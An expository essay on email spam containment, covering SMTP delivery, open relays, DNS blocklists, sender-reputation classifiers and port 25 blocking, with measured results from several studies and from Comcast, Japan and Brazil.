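# Sender reputation, authentication and content filters in the containment of email spam

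## How email is delivered and where spam can be stopped

Email spam is unsolicited bulk email. Large mail providers use a looser definition, which Hearn (2014), who had spent several years on Gmail's abuse team, gave in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* as "whatever our users say spam is". Spam once made up about nine tenths of all email and still makes up nearly half, yet most people see little of it. A common account credits this to controls on who may send: shared lists of bad addresses, scores for senders, checks on their identity, and raids on the machines that sent the most. On this account, programs that read the message text mattered less because spammers could always disguise the text. But Google's own engineers have called spam filtering a success of machine learning. The question now matters to companies that run AI models, which must also choose between filtering content and controlling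 accounts.

Much of the argument depends on what information a mail server has when it must accept or reject a message. Servers pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Its first specification is more than forty years old, and *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft of the next official version, leaves most of the early features unchanged.

### One message, step by step

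*SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the standard that the draft will replace, gives an example in which Smith, at bar.com, writes to Jones, Green and Brown at foo.com. Smith's server looks up foo.com in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of names, to find the machine that receives foo.com's mail, and connects to it.

At this point foo.com's server has only the IP address (the numerical network address) of the connecting machine. This is also the only identifying detail that the machine cannot in practice fake. SMTP runs over TCP, the protocol that sets up a reliable connection, and TCP requires a short exchange before any mail can flow. The connecting machine sends a request, the server replies with a number that an outsider cannot easily guess, and the machine must acknowledge that number. The server sends its reply to the address given in the request, so a machine that gave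 somebody else's address never receives the number and cannot complete the connection. The address does not show who controls the machine, which may belong to a spammer, a provider with millions of honest customers, or a stranger whose computer has a virus. If the operator of foo.com wants no mail from that address, the server can refuse the connection at this stage by sending the code 554 instead of the usual greeting.

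The caller then identifies itself by sending the command EHLO (HELO in older software) with a domain name. It can give any name. In 2008 Klensin allowed a server to compare the name with the calling IP address but forbade it to refuse mail over a mismatch. Klensin and Murchison (2026) dropped that prohibition in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, a companion to the new draft. Operators had learned from experience that a mismatch indicates a badly configured server at best and an abusive one at worst.

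The caller next gives the envelope sender, the address to which error reports should go, in the command MAIL FROM. It can invent this address too, because existing protocols place no restriction on what a sending machine writes there (Kitterman, 2014, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*). The receiving server can at least check that the domain exists. In *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, an early guide for makers of mail server software, Lindberg (1999) reported that this check was already reducing spam, because the first spam programs made up nonsense domains. Lindberg expected the benefit to fade once spammers started to use real addresses.

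The RCPT TO command names a recipient, and the caller repeats it for each one. A spammer has little reason to lie here, since mail to a false address won't be delivered. In Klensin's example, the server accepts Jones and Brown but refuses Green, who has no mailbox there. A caller that tries many nonexistent names in a row is probably guessing addresses, and Klensin thought it reasonable for the server to close the connection.

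So far the two machines have exchanged a few short lines, and the server has not received any of the message. Connection-time filtering refuses mail at this stage, based on evidence about the sending machine.

The DATA command starts the transfer of the message, a header and a body, and a line containing only a full stop ends it. The header includes the From line that the reader will see. SMTP treats this line as ordinary text, so the sender can write anything in it, and it need not match the envelope sender. The two addresses often differ in legitimate mail. For example, a mailing list puts its own address on the envelope, so that errors go to the list's operator, and leaves the author's address in the From line. The header also contains "Received" lines, one from each server that handled the message. The receiving server can rely on the newest line because it writes that line itself, using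 the IP address from the TCP connection. The sender may have forged the older ones, and Klensin and Murchison advise against trusting them automatically.

After the full stop that ends the message, the server gives its last reply. The code 250 means that it has taken responsibility for the message and must either deliver it or report the failure. If the server refuses the message before then, the message stays with the sending machine, and an honest sender normally gets a failure notice from their own provider. Once the server has accepted the message, sending a failure notice or silently deleting the message are both worse options. The notice goes to the envelope sender, which may be a stranger whose address a spammer forged. Silent deletion can lose wanted mail unnoticed; Klensin permitted it in practice but called it "extremely dangerous". Lindberg had advised servers to refuse during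 the exchange, partly to save storage. One 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of the same provider took up 100 megabytes, and a state-of-the-art disk in 1999 held forty times that.

The usual middle course is to accept the message and then sort it into the inbox or a junk folder. SMTP plays no part in this sorting. By this stage the provider has all the evidence it will get, except for any report the reader makes with the "report spam" button. But errors are harder to notice, because when a wanted message lands in the junk folder (a false positive), the sender gets no notice and the reader may never look there.

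### Why nothing checked the sender

Postel (1975), in *On the Junk Mail Problem*, described the ARPA network, from which the internet grew, some years before SMTP existed. A machine on that network could not refuse messages selectively, so it had to read everything that arrived to get the messages it wanted. In Postel's example, the unwanted messages came from a malfunctioning machine, which suggests that people on this small network of research sites worried more about breakdown than fraud. Under those conditions, it was sensible to design a protocol that delivered whatever it could.

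The habit of accepting mail without strictly checking the sender outlasted the small network, partly because a strict check would have disrupted some legitimate mail. People send mail on behalf of others, and they direct replies and error reports to special mailboxes. Klensin conceded in 2008 that even fairly casual users could forge mail well enough to fool a naive recipient, but still called efforts to stop people from entering other people's addresses "largely misguided".

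In the mid-1990s most mail servers were open relays, which let anyone connect and send mail through them to anyone else. Administrators left them open so that users' mail would still get out when their own server was down. *The return of the open relays* (2013), by the blocklist publisher Spamhaus, dates the abuse to about 1997, when a company called Cyber Promotions began to send advertising on a massive scale from its own servers. After administrators around the world blocked its IP addresses, the company sent its advertising through other firms' servers without permission, and kept changing which ones it used. Relaying also took few of the spammer's own resources. RIPE, a forum of European network operators, described how a spammer could send a relay one copy of a message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would then send a copy to each.

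This undermined the one field the receiving server could rely on, the connecting IP address. The address was genuine, but it belonged to an innocent company that also used it to send ordinary mail.

Lindberg's remedy was for a server to accept a message only if the recipient belongs to a domain it serves or the connecting client is on its list of authorised users. Software makers built this rule into their default settings. Blocklists of known open relays put pressure on administrators who had not adopted it, because other servers rejected their users' mail.

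Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, tracked the decline of open relays for the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association. In each of five surveys, Hoffman tried to send a test message through each of 500 randomly chosen mail servers. The share that delivered it fell from 51.8% in January 1998 to 17.6% in July 1999 and 6.4% in January 2001. By August 2002, only two of the 500 did. The amount of spam reaching a typical user rose significantly over the last eighteen months of that period, and Hoffman concluded that the amount of spam is unrelated to the number of open relays.

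I think that conclusion outruns the data.

The survey covered servers in the addresses on the consortium's own mailing lists, whose subscribers probably kept their servers in better order than most. Spamhaus estimated that between 200,000 and 250,000 open relays were active in 2002, more than enough for a spammer who needs a few at a time. No one knows how much spam there would have been without the clean-up. It is still safe to conclude that administrators closed nearly all the relays in Hoffman's samples and that spam grew anyway, a finding that matters for every later defence.

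Lindberg had predicted that if 99% of servers refused to relay, spammers would find the remaining 1% or connect to each recipient's server directly, despite the extra work. During 2003 spammers moved to other people's insecure machines, including home computers infected with viruses, and by 2005 or 2006 open relays no longer mattered much. Spamhaus still listed about 4,000 of them in 2012 and 2013, and most of the new ones came from badly configured firewalls and email security appliances.

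### Where a defence can act

The earliest place to stop spam is the sender's network. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging abuse, advises internet providers to manage the mail that leaves their customers' computers. A webmail company can check new sign-ups, limit how much each account sends, and close accounts. Hearn saw no substitute for stopping spam at the source. These operators know more about the sender than any receiver will, but they have the weakest motive to act because most of the harm falls on other people's customers. Cyber Promotions was able to keep sending from its own servers because its provider was unwilling to disconnect it.

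When a server connects to deliver mail, the receiver can refuse the mail based on the server's IP address. This uses almost no computing resources per message, and spammers cannot get around it by rewording the text. However, it blocks everyone who shares the address.

Once the text of a message has arrived, the receiver can also check its words, links, images and attachments. A server can do this before accepting the message, because it may read the whole message and still refuse it in its last reply. In practice, much of the checking happens after acceptance, before the message is placed in the inbox or the junk folder.

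The last place to stop spam is outside the mail system. Spammers want to sell something, and as Hearn pointed out, the link to the shop has to work however they phrase the offer. Domain registrars, web hosts and payment companies can therefore hurt a spammer without handling any email, as can anyone who disconnects the servers that control the infected computers.

A statistical content classifier, the main tool for judging text, learns from examples of spam and wanted mail. The program splits each message into tokens, usually words. Brunton's *Spam*, a history of the subject, explains that their human meaning is more or less irrelevant to the program, which uses how often each token occurs and which others it appears with. If "refinance" occurs in 2% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail, its presence multiplies the odds that a new message is spam by twenty. The simplest classifiers start from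 the overall odds of spam, multiply by the ratio for every token as if words occurred independently of one another, and send the message to the junk folder if the result passes a threshold. A spammer can avoid the factor of twenty by writing "ref1nance", which readers still understand but the program has never counted. The trick may not work for long. Once enough users report such messages, "ref1nance" becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because hardly any honest sender writes it. The spammer then needs a new disguise, and whether spam keeps getting through depends on how easily spammers can devise disguises and how fast the program learns them.

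Fixed patterns, the older filtering method, do not adapt to new spam. Hearn recalled that spammers evaded them easily by randomising text, and that one of Gmail's patterns had blocked the mail of an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina, whose full name contains "viagra" if the space is ignored.

Because these defences run in sequence, each one receives only the mail that the earlier ones let through, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes. If a blocklist stops 80 of 100 spam messages and a classifier catches 19 of the remaining 20, the classifier has stopped 19% of all the spam, or 95% of the spam that reached it. Neither figure shows how many of the blocklist's 80 the classifier would have caught by itself. Measuring that requires switching the blocklist off, or running the classifier on mail that the server would normally have refused unread.

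### What "contained" can mean

Containing spam can mean that spammers send fewer messages, that spam makes up a smaller share of all email, or that fewer spam messages reach readers. One can happen without the others. If 900 of every 1,000 messages are spam and the amount of wanted mail then grows from 100 to 900, the share of spam falls from 90% to 50% although spammers send as much as before. Better filters can increase the number of spam messages sent, because a spammer who loses nine tenths of the audience can try to win it back by sending ten times as many, as long as sending stays cheap.

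Botnets, networks of infected computers under one controller's command, send far more spam than readers see. Hearn, who recalled spending very little time thinking about botnets while on the Gmail team, wrote that they produced enormous amounts of spam but that this spam was also the easiest to filter. Disconnecting a large botnet could therefore cut the world's spam traffic sharply with little change to what Gmail users see in their inboxes. A few hundred messages from hijacked accounts with good reputations could reach those inboxes while adding almost nothing to total traffic.

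Spam counts also depend on where in the delivery process they are taken. A server that refuses a connection cannot count the messages the sender was waiting to deliver. If it refuses with a temporary error, an ordinary mail server will queue the message and try again, so a log of refusals may count one message several times. A company that measures spam after applying its blocklist will report a lower share than one that measures before, even when both receive the same mail.

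## Shared blocklists of sending addresses

The IP address is the only information about a connecting machine that a mail server can rely on, but a single server seldom has much data about any one address. A spammer with a million recipients may send only a few messages to each company, and those messages have arrived by the time the company recognises the address as a source of spam. Operators who share the addresses they have identified can refuse a machine the first time it connects to them, if others have already reported it.

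### From a router feed to a DNS lookup

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began to keep a list of addresses that had sent them spam, and other operators soon wanted copies. According to Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, they first distributed it as a feed for routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. Packet Clearing House's *MAPS RBL BGP Cisco config FAQ* explains that a router using the feed discarded every packet addressed to a listed machine. The spammer's request to connect still reached the server, but the server's reply was discarded, so no connection formed.

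In *BGP blackholing spam*, Bush (1997) recommended the feed to other network operators that September. Bush could not guess how much work the project would take, but expected most of it to be maintaining the list of spam sources, not the feed.

The feed also cut off all traffic with a listed network, not just email. Vixie (2008), in *History Question*, credits a colleague, Eric Ziegast, with the fix. In October 1997 Ziegast was tidying the configuration of the company's mail server and disliked blocking all traffic when blocking email would do. Ziegast converted the router list into entries in the DNS, which mail servers already consulted for every delivery, and wrote a four-line rule that made the mail server look up connecting addresses there. Any operator could now use the list without configuring a router.

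The original list became the Realtime Blackhole List of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), and others soon started their own. One was a list of open relays dating from May 1999, which MAPS took over and renamed, according to the list's creator in Spam Resource's *MAPS ancient history* (2008).

A few engineers whom nobody had appointed could cut a company off from many of its customers by listing its addresses. MAPS was so sure of its right to publish that it put up a page called "How to Sue Us". Surf Wiki's copy of Wikipedia's article on MAPS records three lawsuits in 2000, including one from the polling firm Harris Interactive. The usual defence is that a list operator only publishes an opinion, and each mail server's manager decides whether to act on it. Levine also holds managers responsible, saying that those who use a list hand part of the running of their servers to its operator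 and should check that they agree with its policies. The defence weakens as a list becomes popular. If a thousand servers refuse a sender because of the same entry, the sender can in practice appeal only against the operator's decision to list it, and the operator has no obligation to the sender.

### How a server looks up an address

Levine's document describes the method mail servers still use to check blocklists. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to a server that uses the blocklist at bad.example.com. The server reverses the four numbers of the address, adds the list's domain name, and looks up the address of 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com in the DNS, as if it were looking for a website.

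If the DNS replies that no such name exists, the caller is not on the list and the server carries on. If the DNS returns an address, the caller is listed. The address is usually 127.0.0.2, which serves only as a code. Addresses that begin with 127 always refer to the computer that uses them, so a program that mistakes the code for a destination sends nothing out to the network. The server can also request a text entry under the same name, which gives the reason for the listing and often a link to a web page with details. The server then refuses the mail and includes that text in the error message, so that an honest sender can find out what went wrong.

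The numbers run backwards because a domain name starts with its most specific part and an IP address ends with it. After the reversal, all the addresses in a range share the same ending, so the operator can list 256 of them with the single entry *.2.0.192.bad.example.com. This saves space but also makes it very easy to block addresses near a spammer's.

Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* says a lookup typically takes a few milliseconds and uses far less computing power than a content classifier or a virus scanner. Servers also cache recent answers, so repeated connections from the same machine don't each trigger a new query. Some administrators refuse mail on a single listing, while others add the result to a score along with other evidence.

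The method fails badly when a list gives wrong answers. Some operators shut down their lists by listing every address on the internet, which made any server still using them refuse all mail. In another case, an abandoned list's domain name expired, and its new owner set it to answer every query with the address of a web server. Levine therefore requires every list to include 127.0.0.2 as a test entry and to leave out 127.0.0.1, so that servers can check both.

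Levine also told servers to treat any address in the reply as a listing. Spamhaus has since begun using some replies as error messages. For example, 127.255.255.254 means that the query came through a public DNS service, which Spamhaus does not allow for its free lists. A server that follows Levine's rule will treat this error as a listing and reject mail from every address. Spamhaus says queries through public DNS services are the most common reason its lists can appear to contain the whole internet.

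### Spammers, infected machines and home connections

Spamhaus runs the best-known lists today and says its free servers answer billions of queries a day. It recommends Zen, a combined list whose reply codes show which component lists an address is on. Spamhaus' *Available Zones* gives the codes.

The Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) has the code 127.0.0.2 and covers addresses that Spamhaus believes spammers use, along with the hosting services that support them. An automated part of it, CSS, has the code 127.0.0.3. The Exploits Blocklist (XBL) has the code 127.0.0.4 and covers computers that show signs of infection. These computers send spam, though their owners are usually victims of the infection.

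The Policy Blocklist (PBL) covers ranges of addresses that should never deliver mail directly to a recipient's server, whether or not they have sent spam. Spamhaus' *The Policy Blocklist* dates the list's creation to early 2007. Most of the addresses are home connections. People at home normally log in to a mail server run by their internet provider or a webmail company, and that server delivers their mail. When a home computer connects directly to a stranger's mail server, a virus is a more likely explanation than a hobbyist running a server. Internet providers report some of the ranges (code 127.0.0.10) and Spamhaus adds others (127.0.0.11). A reply that contains both 127.0.0.4 and 127.0.0.10 suggests an infected computer on a home connection.

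Unlike a list of known offenders, the PBL needs no record of past spam, so it stops even the first message from a newly infected computer. This works only because legitimate mail so rarely comes directly from a home connection. Spamhaus warns website owners not to use the PBL to block visitors, since ordinary people browse the web from the listed addresses.

Operators of the other lists add sending addresses mostly on evidence of spam. Many run spamtraps, which are email addresses that no real person uses and that spammers collect from web pages. Nobody has a good reason to write to a spamtrap, so an operator can list any machine that writes to enough of them. Some operators also use complaints from recipients or check cases by hand. For the XBL, Spamhaus watches traffic at spamtraps and working mail servers for patterns typical of infected machines.

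How an address is removed depends on the list. Palisade's *Email blocklist · The Spamhaus Project*, a vendor's guide, says CSS entries normally expire about three days after the last spam and XBL entries lapse once the signs of infection stop. Owners can remove an address from either list themselves, but a machine that is still sending spam goes straight back onto CSS. PBL entries don't expire this way because they aren't a response to anything the owner did. To remove one, the owner has to show that the connection has a fixed address and a properly configured mail server. Spamhaus says the change takes about 15 minutes to spread.

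### How much spam the lists caught

Jung and Sit (2004), in *An Empirical Study of Spam Traffic and the Use of DNS Black Lists*, examined mail traffic at MIT from 2000 and 2004. Of the spam sources they identified, 80% were on at least one of seven popular blocklists. This is a percentage of machines, and some send far more spam than others, so the share of spam messages the lists would have stopped could be higher or lower.

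In *Shades of Grey*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian recorded the mail reaching an academic network of 7,000 computers for about ten days in June 2008. They checked the senders of more than a million messages against four blocklists. They identified spam with SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up points from many tests.

| List | Share of spam missed | Share of wanted mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 98.4% | 0.2% |
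| SORBS | 64.8% | 9.5% |
| SpamCop | 34.9% | 2.3% |
| Spamhaus (Zen) | 36.3% | 0.6% |

SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus together missed 21% of the spam. The calculation left out NJABL, which caught too little to change the result much. Of the 67,442 machines that sent the missed spam, only 100 sent the network 20 or more messages, and most were visible for a single second. Such a machine may never send mail to enough spamtraps to be listed. Infected computers produce this pattern, and so does snowshoe sending, in which a spammer deliberately spreads the mail thinly across many sending addresses.

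SpamAssassin was reasonably accurate. On four hand-sorted mailboxes, it missed about 5% of the spam and flagged about 0.5% of the wanted mail. It can also use blocklists itself. If it did so in this study, a listing helped push a message over the spam threshold, which made the lists look somewhat better than they were. Consistent with this, when Sinha and colleagues raised the threshold from 5.0 points to 5.5, the share of wanted mail that Spamhaus appeared to flag jumped from 0.6% to 4.0%, which means that many of the messages scoring between those thresholds came from addresses on its list.

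SORBS's errors are the clearest case of harm to bystanders. It had listed six of Google's mail servers, five of them in the same block of 65,536 addresses, and these servers were sending the network a lot of wanted mail. Sinha and colleagues suggested that this may have happened because Gmail, unlike Yahoo and AOL, did not record the user's own IP address in messages written on its website. Without that address, a list operator could not single out a Gmail spammer and could only block the server that everyone shared.

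Blocklists can also be slow to add addresses that send spam. *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, by Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, reports on two large spamtraps run in March 2007. When the spam arrived, neither Spamhaus nor SpamCop listed the sources of 35% of it at one trap and 10% at the other. A month later, Spamhaus still did not list the sources of 20% of the first trap's spam. These figures cover Spamhaus's SBL and XBL but not its PBL, which was only a few months old and would presumably have listed some of the infected home computers.

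All of these measurements are old, and both spammers and lists have changed since. Spamhaus still tells mail operators that its combined list rejects a large amount of spam with very few false positives, but it gives no percentages. No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this claim.

### Judging how a machine sends

Blocklists go out of date because spammers can easily replace their addresses. Ramachandran and colleagues examined 33 million spam messages to 115 domains and found that, on any given day, about a tenth of the spamming addresses had never appeared at any of those domains before. But a spammer who changes machines usually keeps the same mailing list, so SpamTracker, the system Ramachandran's team developed, tracked which domains each machine sent mail to.

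For each sending address, SpamTracker counts the messages sent to each monitored domain over six hours, which gives a row of numbers *r*. It groups known spammers with similar rows into clusters and averages each cluster to get a profile *c*. A new address gets the score (*r* · *c*) / |*c*| for each profile, and its final score is the highest one. Suppose there are three domains and one profile, (3, 4, 0), whose length |*c*| is 5. An address that sends three messages to the first domain and four to the second scores (9 + 16) / 5 = 5. An address that also sends seven messages, but all to the third domain, scores 0.

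The test used logs from a company that hosted mail for these domains. Its filters had let through 620 messages from addresses that Spamhaus listed the following month. SpamTracker scored 65 of these messages, about a tenth, above 5, and so could have flagged them early. A threshold of 10 would have blocked about 5% of the mail that the company had accepted and only 10% of the mail that it had rejected. Some of that 5% was surely spam, since the company estimated that 15% of its accepted mail was, but nobody knew which messages, so the study could not give a false positive rate. SpamTracker also often had no pattern to detect, because half of the accepted messages came from machines that had sent only one message to one monitored domain in the six hours.

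One of the three researchers, Nick Feamster, then helped to build SNARE, which uses more kinds of evidence. *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, by Hao, Syed and colleagues, uses logs that the security company McAfee collected from about 2,500 mail filtering devices around the world over two weeks in late 2007. SNARE can make a first assessment from the packet that opens the connection. It uses the sender's network, its distance from the recipient (90% of clearly wanted mail travelled 2,500 miles or less), the time of day, and how close other mail senders are in the address space. It also checks whether the sender accepts incoming mail connections, as a real mail server usually does and an infected home computer usually does not. Later it can add the message's length and number of recipients, and averages from the past 24 hours.

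A learning program combined these 13 features into a weighted set of simple rules. Hao and colleagues set it to catch 70% of spam, roughly the share they believed existing blocklists caught. At that setting, it wrongly flagged 0.44% of wanted mail using only the first packet, 0.29% once it had the message's length and recipients, and 0.20% with a day's history. At the last rate, SNARE would stop 66,500 of a provider's 95,000 spam messages and wrongly flag 10 of its 5,000 wanted ones.

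SNARE did much worse on addresses that had not appeared in the training data, although it was meant to handle new addresses. To catch 70% of the spam from these, it had to flag 5.2% of the wanted mail. The test was also easier than real life, because it used only messages that McAfee's system had labelled as certainly spam or certainly wanted. Hao and colleagues suggested using the score to decide which mail a busy server should process first, with slower filters making the final decision.

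SNARE is a classifier trained on labelled examples of spam and wanted mail, but it does not use the text of a message, so it belongs with the controls on senders. Evidence that machine learning beat spam is therefore not necessarily evidence for filtering by content.

In *Can Network Characteristics Detect Spam Effectively in a Stand-Alone Enterprise?*, Ouyang, Ray and colleagues tested the idea at the International Computer Science Institute in California, using mail from one week in each of seven months. They used slightly different features and left out the check for open mail connections, a check that can set off security alarms at the other end. On mail that had already passed the institute's blocklists, the first-packet evidence caught between 14% and 36% of the remaining spam each month, at a false positive rate of 0.2%. When they put the blocked mail back in and allowed 0.44% false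 positives, as in the SNARE test, the share of spam caught ranged from 29% in June to 81% in May.

Part of the trouble was that one institute does not receive enough mail to learn which of the world's networks send mostly spam, whereas McAfee could draw on thousands of sites. The blocklists had also removed the easy cases. The third cause, which more data would not fix, was that some messages had the same first-packet features as a message in the opposite category. This was true of about 4,000 of 48,000 messages in May, and no classifier can separate such pairs without more evidence. The group later proposed a pipeline that starts with blocklists and analyzes the text only when the checks that need less computation leave doubt (Ouyang and colleagues (2014), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Email Spam Detection Through Network Characteristics*).

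### Addresses that abusers share with other people

Large mail providers had warned Hao and colleagues that spam sent through webmail accounts was a growing problem. The servers that send this spam also send a great deal of legitimate mail, so any reputation assigned to a server's address, good or bad, will be wrong for some of its users.

*The Abuse Sharing Economy*, by Thomas, Amira and colleagues, measured how common such mixed addresses are. The researchers studied 45 million addresses that had abused at least one of six Google services in two weeks of April 2015, to find out whether one service could protect itself with a list of the addresses that had attacked another. The abuse included spam to Gmail users, fake accounts and fake "likes" on YouTube.

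By blocking the addresses on another service's list, a service could have stopped only 14% of its abusive traffic on average. The most it could have stopped was 13% of Gmail spam and 43% of fake accounts, the latter with a list of addresses that had failed CAPTCHAs. But 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, because many people can share one address and the owner of an infected computer goes on using it. Blocking every address on another service's list would have turned away between 6% and 16% of legitimate new accounts. Thomas and colleagues call these figures upper limits, since some accounts that looked legitimate may have been abuse that Google had not yet noticed, but they still judged outright blocking unacceptable.

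A blocklist entry may also be out of date within a few days and block whoever has the address by then. Two thirds of the abusive addresses were active for only one day, and an ordinary device that used Google daily went through about twenty addresses in the two weeks.

The study also found that, for any one service, between 78% and 96% of the 256-address blocks containing an abusive address contained only one. Listing the whole block would have affected up to 255 neighbours with no recorded abuse of that service. In SNARE, the sender's network was the most useful of thirteen clues, but a sender from a bad network could still get through on the strength of the others. A server that refuses mail on a range listing alone gives the neighbours no such chance.

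Of the six services, email was the best suited to blocklists. The worst 1% of addresses sent 82% of the Gmail spam, and about half of those addresses sent spam every day of the two weeks, so a blocklist would have had time to add them. However, across the six services, the worst 1% were more likely than other abusive addresses to carry legitimate traffic too. Thomas and colleagues suggested that each service use the shared reports in its own classifier, alongside other evidence.

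## Port 25 blocking, greylisting and other obstacles to infected computers

Viruses such as Sobig and MyDoom carried their own SMTP software, so an infected home computer could look up a recipient's mail server in the DNS and deliver to it directly, bypassing its internet provider's servers. From 2003 spammers increasingly sent their mail this way. A column published by USENIX, an association of system administrators and researchers, argued that providers could have greatly slowed these viruses by filtering such connections, and that many did not because filtering costs money.

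The American cable company Comcast had an especially large problem with infected computers. According to a news report on the mailing list Politech, Comcast's customers sent about 800 million messages a day, but only 100 million went through the company's own mail servers. The report attributed almost all of the other 700 million to infected computers.

Blocklists worked poorly against these machines because most providers periodically change a home connection's IP address. Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, cite a week-long study of Hotmail logins in which many addresses passed to a different user almost every day and only about a quarter kept the same user throughout. An infected computer whose address changed daily could use seven addresses in a week.

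Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Effectiveness of Pre-Acceptance Spam Filtering*, classified the machines that sent mail to the University of Wisconsin–Madison in September 2007. Home computers accounted for 89% of the 3.6 million sending addresses and 54% of the spam. Lists of the address ranges that providers assign to homes, such as the Policy Blocklist, could have stopped 38% of the spam. Professional spammers who bought their own connections sent 32% of the spam from about 1% of the addresses. Controls on home connections would not have affected that mail.

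### Blocking port 25

Every TCP connection carries a port number that identifies the service requested from the receiving machine. Port 25 is for mail between servers, so home customers seldom need to connect to it.

*Outbound Port 25 Blocking for Dynamic IP Addresses* (Akagiri, Wakamatsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter on an internet provider's routers. The routers discard any packet sent from a dynamic address, which the provider assigns temporarily, to port 25 on a machine outside a short list of permitted mail servers. Customers' mail programs instead connect to a submission server on port 587 and log in with a name and password. That server then delivers the message over port 25 from its own fixed address, which the filter does not block.

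If a virus on Smith's home computer tries to send 10,000 messages to foo.com over port 25, a provider that blocks the port stops them at its own routers. The block works regardless of what the messages say or how old anyone's blocklist is. If the virus tries port 587 instead, it needs Smith's password, and even then the provider can see which account is sending and limit it. Akagiri and colleagues advise providers to count recipients when they set the limit, because an account allowed 100 messages with 100 recipients each can send 10,000 copies.

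A spammer who controls both a dynamic address and a fixed one can get around the filter by sending packets through the fixed connection with the dynamic address as their source. The recipient's server replies to the dynamic address, where the spammer is also listening, so the connection works even though no outgoing mail crosses the filtered line. A provider can prevent this by blocking replies from outside mail servers to home addresses, or by checking that packets leaving its network carry source addresses that belong there.

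### Comcast, Japan and Brazil

In June 2004 Comcast began to block port 25 for customers whose connections carried heavy mail traffic, as Robert Haskins reported in USENIX's *Recent Spam-Fighting Developments*. Spam from its network fell by 35% in about a month, according to Techdirt's *Comcast's Port Blocking Starting To Work* (2004). The figure was Comcast's own, but *Comcast Port 25 Blocks Result In Less Spam* (Dozix007, 2004) relayed a report that outside estimates from the monitoring service SenderBase seemed to agree. If nearly all of the 700 million messages a day were spam, a 35% cut would have removed about 245 million of them.

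These reports do not compare Comcast with a provider that did nothing in the same month. The closest comparison is within Comcast. In *Port 25*, a message to a list for network operators, Rand (2005) wrote that the Comcast markets without blocking emitted more spam than those with it. Rand also counted about 40,000 infected machines on Comcast's networks in the first four months of 2005. John Levine, who later wrote the description of DNS blocklists, was not "overly impressed" by Comcast's selective method but thought it better than nothing (*SMTP Port Blocking*, 2005). Blocking everyone would have cost more. One operator said Comcast had estimated that doing so and notifying customers would cost $58 million. Merritt (2005) replied in *botted hosts* that anyone can come up with a number to avoid doing the right thing, and that cable modems made it easy to filter individual customers.

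In autumn 2004, most spam in Japan came from Japanese home connections and went to mobile phones, according to *JEAG Update* by Akagiri (2007), who had co-chaired the port 25 group of JEAG, an industry body. The provider Plala started in early 2005 by blocking port 25 only for connections to the mobile companies' servers. Few customers noticed, because more than 99.9% already sent their mail to phones through Plala's own server.

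The law was a harder obstacle. The provider IIJ explains in its *Executive Summary* that port 25 blocking interferes with the secrecy of communications, which Japan's constitution protects. The communications ministry backed the method in August 2005, JEAG recommended full blocking in February 2006, and almost all of its members had adopted it by 2007.

Japan then dropped out of the security company Sophos's ranking of spam-sending countries. Its share of the world's spam fell while the shares of most other countries rose. Because the world total was growing, Japan may not have been sending fewer messages, and Akagiri could only predict that the number would fall too. Japanese providers were receiving several times as much spam as a year earlier, as spammers turned to infected computers abroad. A provider that blocks port 25 protects other providers' users, so Japanese users depended on foreign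 providers to block it too.

Brazil's programme produced the most detailed figures. In 2009 the country had more addresses than any other on the Composite Blocking List (CBL), which covers machines that show signs of infection. To find out who was using these machines, the national incident response team set up decoy computers that looked open to abuse and collected about 525 million messages over 466 days. Faulhaber and Hoepers report in *Port 25 Management in Brazil* (2013) that more than 90% of the spam leaving Brazil had originated abroad, so most of the country's "spammers" were victims whose computers passed on other people's mail.

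Engineers expected to arrange the blocking of port 25 in Brazil in half a dozen meetings with network technicians, but it took years. *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil* (Hoepers, Faulhaber and Steding-Jessen, 2017) explains that many Brazilians bought their connection from a telephone company and their email from another provider. If the telephone companies had blocked port 25 first, these customers could not have sent mail. Under the eventual agreement, the telephone companies started blocking only after the email providers had moved at least 90% of their users to port 587. Hoepers (2013), in *Port 25 Management in Brazil*, told a meeting of response teams that competing companies were also reluctant to admit how large the problem was.

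The last stage began in December 2012. CGI.br, the steering committee that ran the programme, reported the results the following April in *Brazil no longer in the list of top 10 countries* (2013).

| | 2009 | April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian addresses on the CBL | more than 1,000,000 | fewer than 110,000 |
| Share of the whole list | 17% | 2% |
| Rank among countries | 1st | 18th |

These percentages imply that the whole list held roughly six million addresses in both years, so Brazil's fall of about nine tenths does not reflect a general decline in listed machines. But the starting figure is more than three years older than the final stage, and several large botnets lost their control servers in between. Also, the CBL records addresses that send spam, so an infected computer disappears from it once the provider stops its mail, even though the computer is still infected. Reports of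 scans for mail servers on port 25 fell by 76% over the twelve months in which the blocking took effect, according to figures from the response team that IFBA, a Brazilian college, reposted. Given that drop and the timing of the last stage, it is reasonable to credit the programme with much of the improvement, though not with a precise share.

Spammers had found one way around the block before Brazil adopted it. An infected computer can send spam through the provider's own mail server, as its owner's mail program does with ordinary mail. In Internet News' *Experts Clarify ISP Spam Threat*, a security executive pointed out that nobody would blocklist providers' mail servers, because too much ordinary mail depends on them. The article also cited a report from AOL that more than 90% of its incoming spam now came through such servers.

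The Wisconsin study attributed only 0.4% of spam to legitimate servers, which seems to contradict this. But it counted most of these servers as legitimate only if less than a tenth of their mail was spam, so a provider's server that relayed a lot of spam would have failed that test. Machines the study could not classify sent 14% of the spam and 22% of the wanted mail, as one would expect if some were providers' servers with infected customers.

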